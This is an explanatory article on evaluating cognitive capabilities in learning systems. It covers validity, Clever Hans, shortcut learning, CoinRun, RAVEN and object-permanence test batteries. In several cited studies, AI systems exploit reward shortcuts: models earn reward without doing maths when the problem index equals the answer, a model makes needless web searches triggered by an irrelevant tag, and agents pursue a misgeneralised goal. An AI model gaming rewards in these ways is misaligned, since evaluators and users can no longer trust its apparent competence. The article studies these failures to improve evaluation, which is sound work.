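# Internal Validity and Out-of-Distribution Testing in Evaluating the Cognitive Capabilities of Learning Systems

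## What a capability claim says and why one success cannot establish it

People who evaluate artificial intelligence often want to know whether a system has a general ability, such as planning, counting, drawing analogies or keeping track of things it cannot see, and not only whether it solved the problems it was given. Psychologists call such abilities cognitive because they concern how a creature takes in, stores and uses information. The systems discussed here are learning systems, programs that acquire their behaviour from data or rewards rather than from rules written by hand. Evaluators cannot observe an ability directly, so they infer it from behaviour on tests. This inference can be wrong in either direction, because a system may pass without having the ability or fail despite having it.

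*Performance* is what a system did on particular tasks, usually given as a pass rate, while *capability* is what it can do across a range of situations. A capability claim therefore covers situations that nobody has tried. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on evaluating AI models, makes the same distinction between performance and "competence", and treats evaluation as an inference from performance to competence. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, argued in 1990 that to explain an animal's action, an experimenter must find out what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in certain specifiable respects.

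### A reward that rolls behind a wall

One example of a cognitive capability is object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when they cannot be perceived. An agent (here a program that controls a body in a simulated arena) has learned by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which rewarded actions become more frequent. It faces a wall, and a ball worth a reward rolls left and disappears behind it. The agent goes forward, turns left round the end of the wall and takes the ball.

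*Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a simulated environment for agents with limbs, includes a test much like this. Food appears on either side of a wall and then moves behind it, where a barrier separates the food from a hole. The food moves faster at the harder levels.

The agent in the example may understand that the ball still exists and go to where it must be. Or its training may have often rewarded it for going forward and turning left, and it has done so again. In that case, it would have made the same trip with no ball in the arena. Going forward and turning left is a *rival policy*, a specific way of behaving that could also pass the test without the capability. The ball happens to be hidden where this habit leads. This overlap is a *confound*, a feature that varies together with the capability under test and could explain the result instead.

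Suppose another agent does understand where the ball went, but steers badly, catches on the corner of the wall and runs out of time. It fails the test and so scores lower than the agent that turned left out of habit.

### Kinds of test and kinds of validity

A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations it learned from, together with how often each occurred. If most of the agent's training arenas had food on the left, that imbalance is part of the distribution. A *task instance* is one concrete version of a task, with its own layout, sizes, colours and positions.

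A *held-out test* consists of instances that the system has not encountered but that come from the training distribution. It catches a system that has merely memorised its training instances, but not the left-turner, because food is on the left about as often in the new arenas as in the old ones. An *out-of-distribution test* uses situations that differ from the training distribution in a stated way; in this case the ball could roll right. Many well-known language benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) were held-out tests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that models often succeeded on them with rules of thumb learned from statistical associations.

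*Internal validity* is the degree to which a result can be attributed to the claimed capability rather than to some other cause. The term comes from experimental psychology, where it concerns causal claims about a treatment. If pupils who took a new reading course read better than pupils who did not, the study is internally valid to the degree that the course made the difference, rather than, say, keener pupils signing up for it. When evaluating learning systems, the supposed cause is a capability and the effect is a pass. A psychologist can randomly assign pupils to the reading course, but an evaluator usually cannot give object permanence to half of the agents and remove it from the rest, and must change the tasks instead. Internal validity thus becomes a property of a *battery*, a set of tasks designed together so that their results can be compared. An agent that has the capability should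 show a different pattern of successes across the tasks from one that has only a left-turning habit.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds beyond the tasks and conditions tested. A battery of tests might provide strong evidence that an agent tracks balls behind walls in one simulator without showing whether it would track a pedestrian behind a parked van.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is named after. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark for analogical reasoning, which has construct validity to the extent that its scores predict the more general ability. An agent could follow balls behind walls for the intended reason and still lose track of objects placed in a box. If evaluators had tested it only with walls, their result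 would be sound, but it would not show that the agent can track hidden objects in general.

### Why behaviour leaves the explanation open

Philosophers call the difficulty with the rolling reward *underdetermination*, meaning that the available evidence does not settle what to believe about a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms. In contrastive underdetermination, the data support two hypotheses equally well, as the agent's success supports both understanding and habit. In holist underdetermination, a result conflicts with a hypothesis, but a background assumption may be wrong instead. The clumsy agent's failure conflicts with the claim that it has object permanence only if one assumes that it can steer. Similarly, researchers have attributed some negative results in chimpanzees to poor experimental design and proposed better controls, rather than give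 up the hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others can see. This response can be good science or special pleading, and the failed experiment alone is not enough to tell which.

One old way to choose between explanations of a success is Morgan's Canon, a rule from early animal psychology that forbids crediting an action to a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain it. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) are among those who still defend it. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, they present it as a guard against reading human traits into large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on large quantities of text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have rejected the canon, partly because "higher" and "simpler" have no single meaning and partly because different kinds of simplicity favour different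 explanations.

The rolling reward example supports the critics. After one trial, "it turns left" is surely the simpler explanation. After successes in twenty different layouts, an explanation based on habit may need a separate habit for each, and the single hypothesis of object permanence starts to look simpler. Tomasello and Call made a similar argument about chimpanzees, that an account based on learned rules required a new rule for every experimental result. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot replace further tests. The philosopher Julian Reiss holds that a hypothesis gains warrant when alternatives are eliminated, and that the warrant grows with the number and plausibility of those alternatives.

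### What Pfungst did with Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Hans became famous for adding, reading, telling the time and naming musical notes, tapping out his answers with a hoof. To investigate possible fraud, the psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a commission of 13 experts, which found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. Hans could perform without his owner and trainer, Wilhelm von Osten. Many observers concluded from the absence of fraud that the horse could think, without considering other explanations.

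In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes his experiments on the horse Hans, most of which took place in a canvas tent in the courtyard of its owner, von Osten. He began by alternating trials in which the questioner did not know the answer with trials in which the questioner did, so that nobody could blame a failure on a tired horse or unfamiliar conditions. When Hans had to read numbers from cards that no person present could see, he was right in 8% of 49 tests; when the questioner knew the number, he was right in 98% of 42. For a card with an 8 on it, Hans tapped 14 times when the questioner did not know the card and 8 times when the questioner did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, against 29 of 31 when the two men knew the result.

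This control ruled out the claim that Hans read and calculated unaided. It did not identify the help he was getting, or the sense through which he got it. Pfungst therefore hid the questioner. A slate in front of the questioner's face gave confusing results: Hans still answered correctly when Pfungst held the slate himself, and never when another person held it for him. Large blinders on the horse were more decisive. In the 35 tests in which Hans certainly could not see the questioner he was right 6% of the time, and in the 56 in which he could, 89%. The horse wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the gap. (The figures often circulate under the wrong description. Horse Journals, for one, gives the 6% as the result for a questioner who did not know the answer.)

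An earlier series of tests with smaller blinders shows how easily a control can fail. In 39 of the 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen around the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as tests without sight. This put Hans's score without sight of the questioner at a little over half, which made it seem that he did not need visual signs.

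Pfungst then found the cue. Questioners leaned slightly forward after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Observers with stopwatches put the average delay between jerk and reaction at 0.45 seconds. A questioner who made these movements deliberately could get any answer he liked. Besides evidence that Hans was not doing arithmetic, Pfungst now had a rival policy that explained the tapping and that he could trigger himself.

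Hans tended to tap three times under all sorts of conditions, so Pfungst gave little weight to correct answers of "three", just as an evaluator should give little weight to a correct left turn by an agent that always turns left. Hans also answered 4 of 14 calendar questions correctly when he should have been without help, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know the dates. Pfungst had planned to close the inquiry in von Osten's favour if Hans passed with a questioner who did not know the answers. The keeper's presence is good reason to think this would have been premature, because such a pass rules out only the questioner as a source of cues.

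### From horses and infants to machines

Researchers who experiment on animals and infants now learn this kind of suspicion in their training. Mitchell illustrates it with a long dispute about babies. In 2007 psychologists reported that infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill more often than for one that had pushed it down, and concluded that infants judge social behaviour. They had run controls, including one for a liking for upward motion. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants' preference moved with it, and when both scenes had a bounce, the infants split evenly. One of the 2007 psychologists replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that the second group had made the climber's goal hard to recognise. A replication across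 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

Researchers first applied these methods to machines by testing agents in simulated spaces, where an experimenter can rebuild an animal test almost exactly. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) set out design principles from animal experiments as a model for AI tests. One is that the experimenter should be able to assume, or have already shown, that the subject has the basic functions a task requires, such as moving about and recognising shapes. Otherwise, an agent might fail because it moves clumsily, even if it has the ability being tested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the associated testbed held 300 tasks in 12 categories by 2019.

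More recent appeals mainly concern language models. Rane and colleagues ask evaluators to design control conditions "with an adversarial attitude", vary the test materials, study how a system fails as well as how often, keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism, and give the system a fair chance to show what it can do. As a warning, they cite a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a delay, had to choose its match. The chimpanzees were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular combinations of pictures instead of the simple matching strategy a person would use.

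Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give equal weight to the opposite error, wrongly concluding that a capability is absent. Early studies judged that domestic dogs lack object permanence because they failed a test, but later work found that the test's moving container had distracted them. Mitchell mostly criticizes research habits. She lists six principles and says that AI evaluators largely ignore the one she considers perhaps the most important, designing controls for alternative strategies.

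Designing the controls for Hans required a list of other ways he could get the answer, but no theory of how horses think. The same approach can be applied to language models, though each kind of system needs its own list. It is still fair to doubt how far the analogy extends, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge the view that language models, which need enormous amounts of text, differ too much from any animal for the comparison to be worthwhile.

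### Stating the theory first

Controls presuppose some idea of what having the capability would involve. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should write this idea down before they report a score. Nearly all current evaluations, they point out, already rely on a theory without stating it. The theory is classical test theory, which early twentieth-century psychologists devised for people:

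observed score = true score + random error

If the error averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability, a simple average over enough questions approaches the agent's real ability. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI systems are often systematic, since wording, format and settings push scores in particular directions. For example, if an agent always turns left and the ball always rolls left, the habit inflates every score, and more trials of the same kind bring the average no closer to the agent's real ability.

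Of the alternatives they describe, cognitive diagnostic models suit the rolling reward best. Such a model lists the skills each task requires and gives each task two probabilities. The *slip* probability, *s*, is the chance that a system with the required skills fails anyway. The *guess* probability, *g*, is the chance that a system without them passes, by luck or by a shortcut (a learned rule that gives right answers without the intended capability). An evaluator must also decide how the skills combine. Fetching the ball plausibly takes object permanence, memory and navigation together. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, analyse a similar task in these terms and observe that nobody can tell from a single failure which of the three was missing. If the agent does well on other tasks that require navigation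 and memory, the missing skill is more likely to be object permanence.

With the two probabilities one can work out what a single trial is worth. To keep the sum short, let *s* cover every reason for which an agent with object permanence might fail, bad steering included, and let *p* be the evaluator's confidence before the trial that the agent has the capability. By Bayes' rule, the confidence after a pass is

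*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

Suppose that *p* is 50% and *s* is 10%. If the agent's training favoured left turns so heavily that an agent without object permanence would pass 90% of the time, confidence after a pass is still 50%, so the trial provides no evidence. If such an agent would pass only 10% of the time, the same pass raises confidence to 90%. A failure can also be weak evidence. If an agent steers so badly that it would fail 70% of the time with object permanence and 90% of the time without it, a failure lowers confidence only from 50% to about 44%.

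The evaluator has to assume values for *s* and *g*, and Jo and Wilson are clear that no theory of capability is simply the correct one. In their experiments, different theories led to different readings of the same benchmark results. But when the theory is explicit, a critic can at least challenge specific assumptions. Someone who doubts that the agent has object permanence can argue that *g* was higher than the evaluator assumed and name the habit that would raise it.

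## How trained systems come to rely on shortcuts

The left-turning agent's habit is a shortcut it learned in training, and other learning systems acquire shortcuts in much the same way. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut. However, an example using pictures of stars and moons is enough to show how a system learns one.

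Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network (layers of simple units whose connections change during training) to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images with the shapes in these same positions. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by location.

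### What the training signal leaves open

Training adjusts a system so that its average reward over the training distribution goes up. For a policy *π*, that average is

*R*(*π*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · *r*(*x*, *π*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs in training and *r* is the reward that the policy earns there. A situation that never occurs has a *P*(*x*) of zero and drops out of the sum. If two policies earn the same reward in every training situation, their averages are equal, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

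At least three rules classify the stars and moons perfectly: using shape, using location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data favors that rule, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that the network could not have inferred it.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Often a shortcut gives the same answer as the intended rule in most training trials, but not all. Suppose a system must choose which of two boxes holds a reward, and a lamp lights up over the correct box in 95% of training trials. A system that follows the lamp is right exactly as often as the lamp is, so it scores 95% in training. It also scores 95% on a held-out test, because the new trials come from the same distribution. If evaluators instead light the lamp over a randomly chosen box, the system's score drops to 50%.

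Another system might work out where the reward is but make mistakes in 5% of trials, regardless of the lamp. It would also score 95% on the held-out test, and would still score 95% if the lamp were random. The lamp is wrong in about 50 of every 1,000 held-out trials. The lamp-follower fails all of these, while the other system fails two or three. These trials therefore provide some evidence of which system follows the lamp, but the overall score does not show it. If the lamp had always been right in training, the held-out test would contain no such trials.

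Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on artificial data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number predicted the correct class 95% of the time by a simple cut-off, with high values meaning one class and low values the other. Each of the other 49 predicted the class perfectly, but only by a more complicated rule, because the two classes alternated across seven bands of values. The networks scored 94–95% on held-out data. When the experimenters shuffled the simple number to make it uninformative, accuracy fell to 50%, even though the other 49 numbers still predicted the class perfectly. Networks of the same kind, trained on the same amount of data without the simple number, reached 100%. The networks could therefore learn the complicated rule, but the presence of an easier one kept them from using it.

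### What tips the balance between rules

This tendency to learn simple rules is called *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes, but a cue can be easy to learn for other reasons. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a clue to the class. The two clues were correlated, so an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, and the experimenters counted only reliance beyond that as excessive. When the circle was made larger, a standard image network relied on it excessively, even when the square was the better clue. In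 related tests without images, linear models showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

A learner's design also affects which shortcuts it can use. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used location to sort stars from moons. In other cases, a designer may not know in advance which feature a system will rely on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

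The amount of training data also plays a part. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every rule, the cost of a rule *p* after *N* training examples is

cost = *L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. A simple shortcut has a low *L*, so it needs the fewest total bits when data are scarce. As the number of examples, *N*, grows, the corrections add up, and a more complex but more accurate rule needs fewer bits in total.

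For the lamp that is right 95% of the time, *D* is about 0.29 bits. If the intended rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description of rule and data after about 3,500 examples. With a lamp that is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. With a lamp that is always right, more data of the same kind will never make the intended rule's total shorter than the lamp rule's.

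Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated strongly with the theory's predictions (0.976). But more data did not always help. When the images also carried watermarks that were complicated but highly predictive in training, networks with enough data switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark. The theory assumes that competing rules use entirely separate features, which is seldom certain in real tasks. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that larger datasets alone will remove shortcuts.

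It is less certain how far a shortcut stops a network from learning other features. Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of digits to photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Every network they trained relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photograph changed nothing. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined this task with a spectral analysis, which ranks the components of a network by importance, and reports that networks generally learn the photograph as well. If so, a network can learn something about the intended feature even when its answers depend on a shortcut.

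### Where confounds sit

A confound gives a shortcut its opportunity, and evaluators are more likely to find one if they know where to look.

Many confounds are in the *stimulus*, the material that the system perceives. Geirhos and colleagues recount that rats once learned to navigate a maze, apparently by using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. This story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system for detecting pneumonia that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

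In multiple-choice tests, the answer options may contain a confound. The correct option may be longer than the others, more often in third place, or different in some other way unrelated to the question. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) deliberately created such a confound by altering the wrong options in a language model's training questions so that particular choices were correct more often than others. The aim was to test whether the model would learn this pattern instead of reasoning about the content.

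Other confounds come from the test procedure, such as the order of the items, the timing, or who is in the room. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, took his answers from the questioner's head movements. More recently, *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) arranged mathematics problems so that each problem's index number was also its correct answer. Language models trained on these problems could earn rewards without doing any mathematics.

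The hardest confound to notice is a *constant of the training world*, a feature that is the same in every training situation. Evaluators can search training data for features that vary with the right answer, but this search will not find a feature that never varies. If the ball in the earlier example had rolled left in every training arena, its direction would have seemed like a background detail.

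### CoinRun and the coin that never moved

The simple video game CoinRun has a constant of this kind. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle levels they have not encountered. The levels are computer-generated and vary widely in layout and difficulty. In every level, the agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only reward.

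Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, usually passing the coin on the way. Because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, the researchers calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often, so they did not ignore it completely. *CoinRun* (2023) similarly compared a trained agent with a heuristic agent, a hand-written program that follows simple rules and lacks the capability being tested. This one chose at random among moving right, jumping right and dropping right. The trained agent beat it by only 3.63%, a margin that might come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

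Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, because running right no longer earned as much reward as going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to collect coins placed anywhere.

The standard agent's behaviour can be interpreted as showing either a missing capability or a different goal, and Langosco and colleagues argue for a different goal. They distinguish *capability generalisation failure*, in which an agent does nothing sensible in new conditions, from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing some other reward. Their formal criterion compares how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable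 they would be if it were following a fixed policy without a goal. If the movements are more probable under the first explanation but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this criterion gave a 99.99% probability that an agent that kept going to the old goal position was pursuing a goal, and a probability of about 7% for one that got stuck when it started from a new position.

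They could not apply the criterion to CoinRun itself because the calculation would be intractable, but they did examine more closely what the agent was pursuing. Its network had two outputs, an *actor* that chose the next move and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. This counts against the hypothesis that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and fits the hypothesis that it had learned to move right. It is hard to say how a goal of moving right differs from a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles.

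For an evaluator, it matters more which capability the test was meant to measure. The results with moved coins support the claim that the agent can get past obstacles in unfamiliar levels. But its successes in the standard game were never good evidence that it can find coins, because it could have succeeded just by running right. The failures show that it does not go after coins in new places, but not whether it can recognise a coin there. The success of agents trained with 2% random coins cannot answer that question, because those are different agents.

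### RAVEN and the answers without a question

The RAVEN dataset, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, has a confound in its answer options. Its puzzles are modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The shapes change along the rows according to rules, such as growing larger from left to right, and the solver must pick the missing panel from eight options. Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

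In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Sheng Hu and colleagues hid the grid and trained models on the eight options alone. This should have made the task impossible, but the best model picked the correct panel more than 90% of the time.

The explanation is that RAVEN generated each wrong option by changing a single attribute of the correct panel. Suppose the correct panel is a small black triangle. The wrong options might be a small black square, a small black circle, a small black pentagon, a medium black triangle, a large black triangle, a small white triangle and a small grey triangle. Six of the eight options are small, six are black and five are triangles. Only the correct panel has the most common value of all three attributes, so a model can find it by majority vote from the options alone.

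Hu and colleagues built a repaired version, Impartial-RAVEN, by generating the options as a branching tree. They start with the correct panel, say a small black triangle, and make a copy with one attribute changed, such as a small black square. They then copy both panels with a second attribute changed, which gives four options, and copy all four with a third changed, which gives eight. Half the options are now triangles and half squares, and size and color are split evenly too. A majority vote over the options therefore cannot identify the correct one, and models that saw only these options scored close to chance.

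The test with the question hidden estimates *g* in the earlier formula, the chance that a system without the capability passes anyway. A high value does not prove that a model ignores the grid when it can see it. Scores on the repaired version are better evidence of that. When Hu and colleagues trained and tested one model on the repaired puzzles, it solved fewer than half, though it had solved more than 90% of the original puzzles with the grid visible. Later specialised models exceeded 90% on the repaired puzzles too, so the low scores apply to the early models and not to neural networks in general. Even if a model scores at chance with the question hidden, it could still use shortcuts that combine the grid and the options.

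### An irrelevant tag that triggers a web search

CoinRun and RAVEN predate today's language models, which can also learn shortcuts from rewards. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web and run code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, and rewarded the model for correct final answers. They then gave it mathematics problems with and without the cue.

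The model searched the web on 40.1% of a set of school-level word problems with the web-index tag and on 0.9% without it. The tag had little effect on a model trained without any cue, which searched on 1.5% of problems with the tag and 0.1% without. Accuracy was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would not have revealed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

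Attaching programming cues to the mathematics problems did not produce a matching habit of running code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned less on the mathematics problems, where its accuracy stayed flat, than on the factual questions, where it rose steadily. They conclude that a model becomes more prone to shortcuts with a tool as it gets better at using that tool. This is plausible, because a cue can only trigger a behaviour the model has learned, but the evidence comes from only two tools, one that the model learned to use well and one that it did not. The content of the cue also mattered. When the experimenters attached the programming cues to the factual questions instead, unnecessary searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

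They also varied how reliably the formatting cue accompanied factual questions. On the harder of two mathematics sets, the cue raised unnecessary searches by 21.7 points when the match was perfect, by about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and not at all at 70%. The effect seems to have a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run of a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The shortcut almost disappeared when the experimenters deducted reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, but this remedy requires someone to already suspect that the model is searching unnecessarily.

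## Control tasks that separate a capability from its rivals

The penalty for unnecessary web searches worked only because someone already suspected the habit. Evaluators who design a battery of tests try to anticipate such habits by listing the rival policies that could pass a test. For each rival, they look for a task on which it would produce a different result from the capability, but which otherwise matches the original.

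To expose the left-turning habit, for example, evaluators can roll the ball to the right, but they must keep the wall, ball, distance and time limit the same. If they also moved the wall further away, an agent could fail because it ran out of time, and the failure would no longer indicate the habit.

Making the wall transparent can help evaluators check whether an agent understands where the ball went but steers badly. Changing the ball's direction does not help with this. With a transparent wall, the route is the same but the ball stays in view, so the agent no longer needs object permanence. An agent that passes with the transparent wall but fails with the opaque one can evidently steer, and its failure has to do with the ball's disappearance. If it fails with both, its failure with the opaque wall is poor evidence that it lacks object permanence.

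### Cups, holes and a blackout

*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) presents a battery that works this way, called O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites). An agent in the simulated arena has a first-person view and can only move around. It has to collect green or yellow balls, avoid red "death zones" and finish before time runs out. According to Burden and colleagues, the full battery has more than 13,000 task instances that require object permanence and more than 250,000 basic ones that do not.

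*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares trained agents with children, mainly using three families of tasks. In all three, the reward disappears from view because it moves, not because the agent has turned away.

The three-cup task comes from a set of tests for primates published in 2007. In the original, an experimenter hides a reward under one of three identical upturned cups and lets the animal lift one. A wrong choice ends the trial. In the arena, the reward falls into one of three walled areas, each with its own ramp. The ramps let the agent in but not out, so it cannot pass by searching the areas one after another.

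In the grid task, the agent stands on top of a large ramp and watches the reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It must then go down the ramp and drop into the right hole. This arena has no walls that could hide the reward.

The chick task is modelled on experiments that Chiandetti and Vallortigara published in 2011, in which day-old chicks had to find hidden objects. A ball rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side and may end up behind a wall. The simulator freezes the agent while the ball rolls, so the agent cannot chase it. In some versions the lights also go out while the ball is still equally far from both sides and come back on after it has disappeared, so the agent never sees it go behind anything. The agent has to work out the hiding place from the direction the ball was rolling or from the walls, since there may be only one wall, or one of two may be too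 low to hide a ball.

### Controls with the reward in view

Each family has control tasks that keep the rough layout but leave the reward visible. In the cup controls, the walls are transparent or absent. In the grid controls, the holes are too shallow to hide the ball, and in the chick controls, the ball rolls to a place the agent can still see. If an agent does well on these controls but badly on the tests, ramps, lava and distance do not explain its failures.

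Controls are hard to match perfectly. Removing the walls also makes the route easier. A transparent wall keeps the route but adds a difficulty, because an agent that heads straight for whatever it sees may get stuck against the wall. Using both kinds of control helps because no single mismatch affects them all.

Memory is harder to separate from object permanence. The agent needs neither when the ball is in view, so if it does worse when the ball is hidden, it could lack either one. Burden and colleagues therefore treat memory as a separate ability and record how long the ball is out of sight in each task. If an agent finds balls that have been hidden for a moment but not those hidden for a few seconds, it is more likely to be forgetting them than to lack object permanence.

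The 2024 comparison also includes roughly 240 basic tasks, with the same objects in simpler arrangements. In one, the agent starts on a platform with a reward on its right and a death zone on its left. Others require it to go round a death zone, climb a ramp or walk round a transparent wall. Psychologists who test chicks or apes seldom need such tasks, because they can usually assume that a hungry animal values food and can walk over to it. Researchers can't assume this of an artificial agent, because what it values and can do depends entirely on its training. An agent that cannot reach a ball in plain sight will also fail the controls and the tests. This is a *floor effect*, in which scores are so low on every task that comparing them is uninformative.

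### Agents that lack the capability by design

Evaluators also need to know how often an agent without object permanence would pass. The pass rate for pure guessing is easy to calculate on a multiple-choice test, but in an arena the chance of bumping into a reward depends on how the agent moves. Voudouris and colleagues therefore built five random agents. Three repeatedly walk a random distance and turn through a random angle. The other two pick one of the nine available actions at random and repeat it for a random number of steps. Their pooled results, across all five agents, set the chance level.

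A random agent is a weak baseline, though. It ignores a ball right in front of it, so almost any agent that has learned to seek rewards should beat it. The heuristic agent in the same study is a stronger baseline. It follows three rules: approach a visible reward, move away from a visible death zone, and go round a wall when one is in front of the agent or the agent has stopped moving. It has no memory, so a ball stops affecting its behaviour once out of sight, but it can still find a hidden reward by chance while going round walls. Voudouris and colleagues count only a score above both the random agents and the heuristic agent as robust evidence of object permanence.

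Beating the heuristic agent is a sensible minimum requirement, but that agent represents only one rival explanation. An agent with the same rules and a memory for places would beat it without understanding anything about hidden objects, while an agent with object permanence but poor steering could score below it. The study therefore also compares each agent's performance on the tests with its own performance on the controls. The heuristic agent provides a check on this comparison because it should do worse on the tests, as it did in all three families.

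### Which policy passes which task

Two of the rivals in the 2024 study are policies that a trained agent could plausibly learn. One is to go to where the reward was last visible and search from there. The other is to go behind the largest wall. The table compares them with the left-turning habit and the heuristic agent. It assumes that every agent steers well and that all except the left-turner head for any reward they can see.

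| Policy | Cup test | Grid test | Chick test with blackout | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Go where the reward was last seen | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Go behind the largest wall | Passes only by luck, as the three walls are equally wide | Passes only by luck, as there are no walls | Passes many | Passes |
| Approach visible rewards only | Passes only by luck | Passes only by luck | Passes only by luck | Passes |
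| Go forward and turn left | Passes only if the reward is on the left | Passes only if the reward is on the left | Passes only if the reward is on the left | Passes only if the reward is on the left |

After a blackout, an agent that goes where it last saw the ball ends up in the middle of the arena, where there is no ball. In the version that Burden and colleagues describe, it falls into lava. The same policy passes the cup and grid tests, because there the ball is still where the agent last saw it. Going behind the largest wall works after a blackout but fails the cup and grid tests. This is why Voudouris and colleagues call the two sets of tasks an important pair.

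An average over all the tests would hide the pattern, so evaluators have to report each family separately. The 2024 selection has 1,512 cup tests, 192 grid tests and 126 chick tests. An agent that steered perfectly and always went to where it last saw the reward could fail every test with a blackout and still pass every cup and grid test, which together make up 93% of the total.

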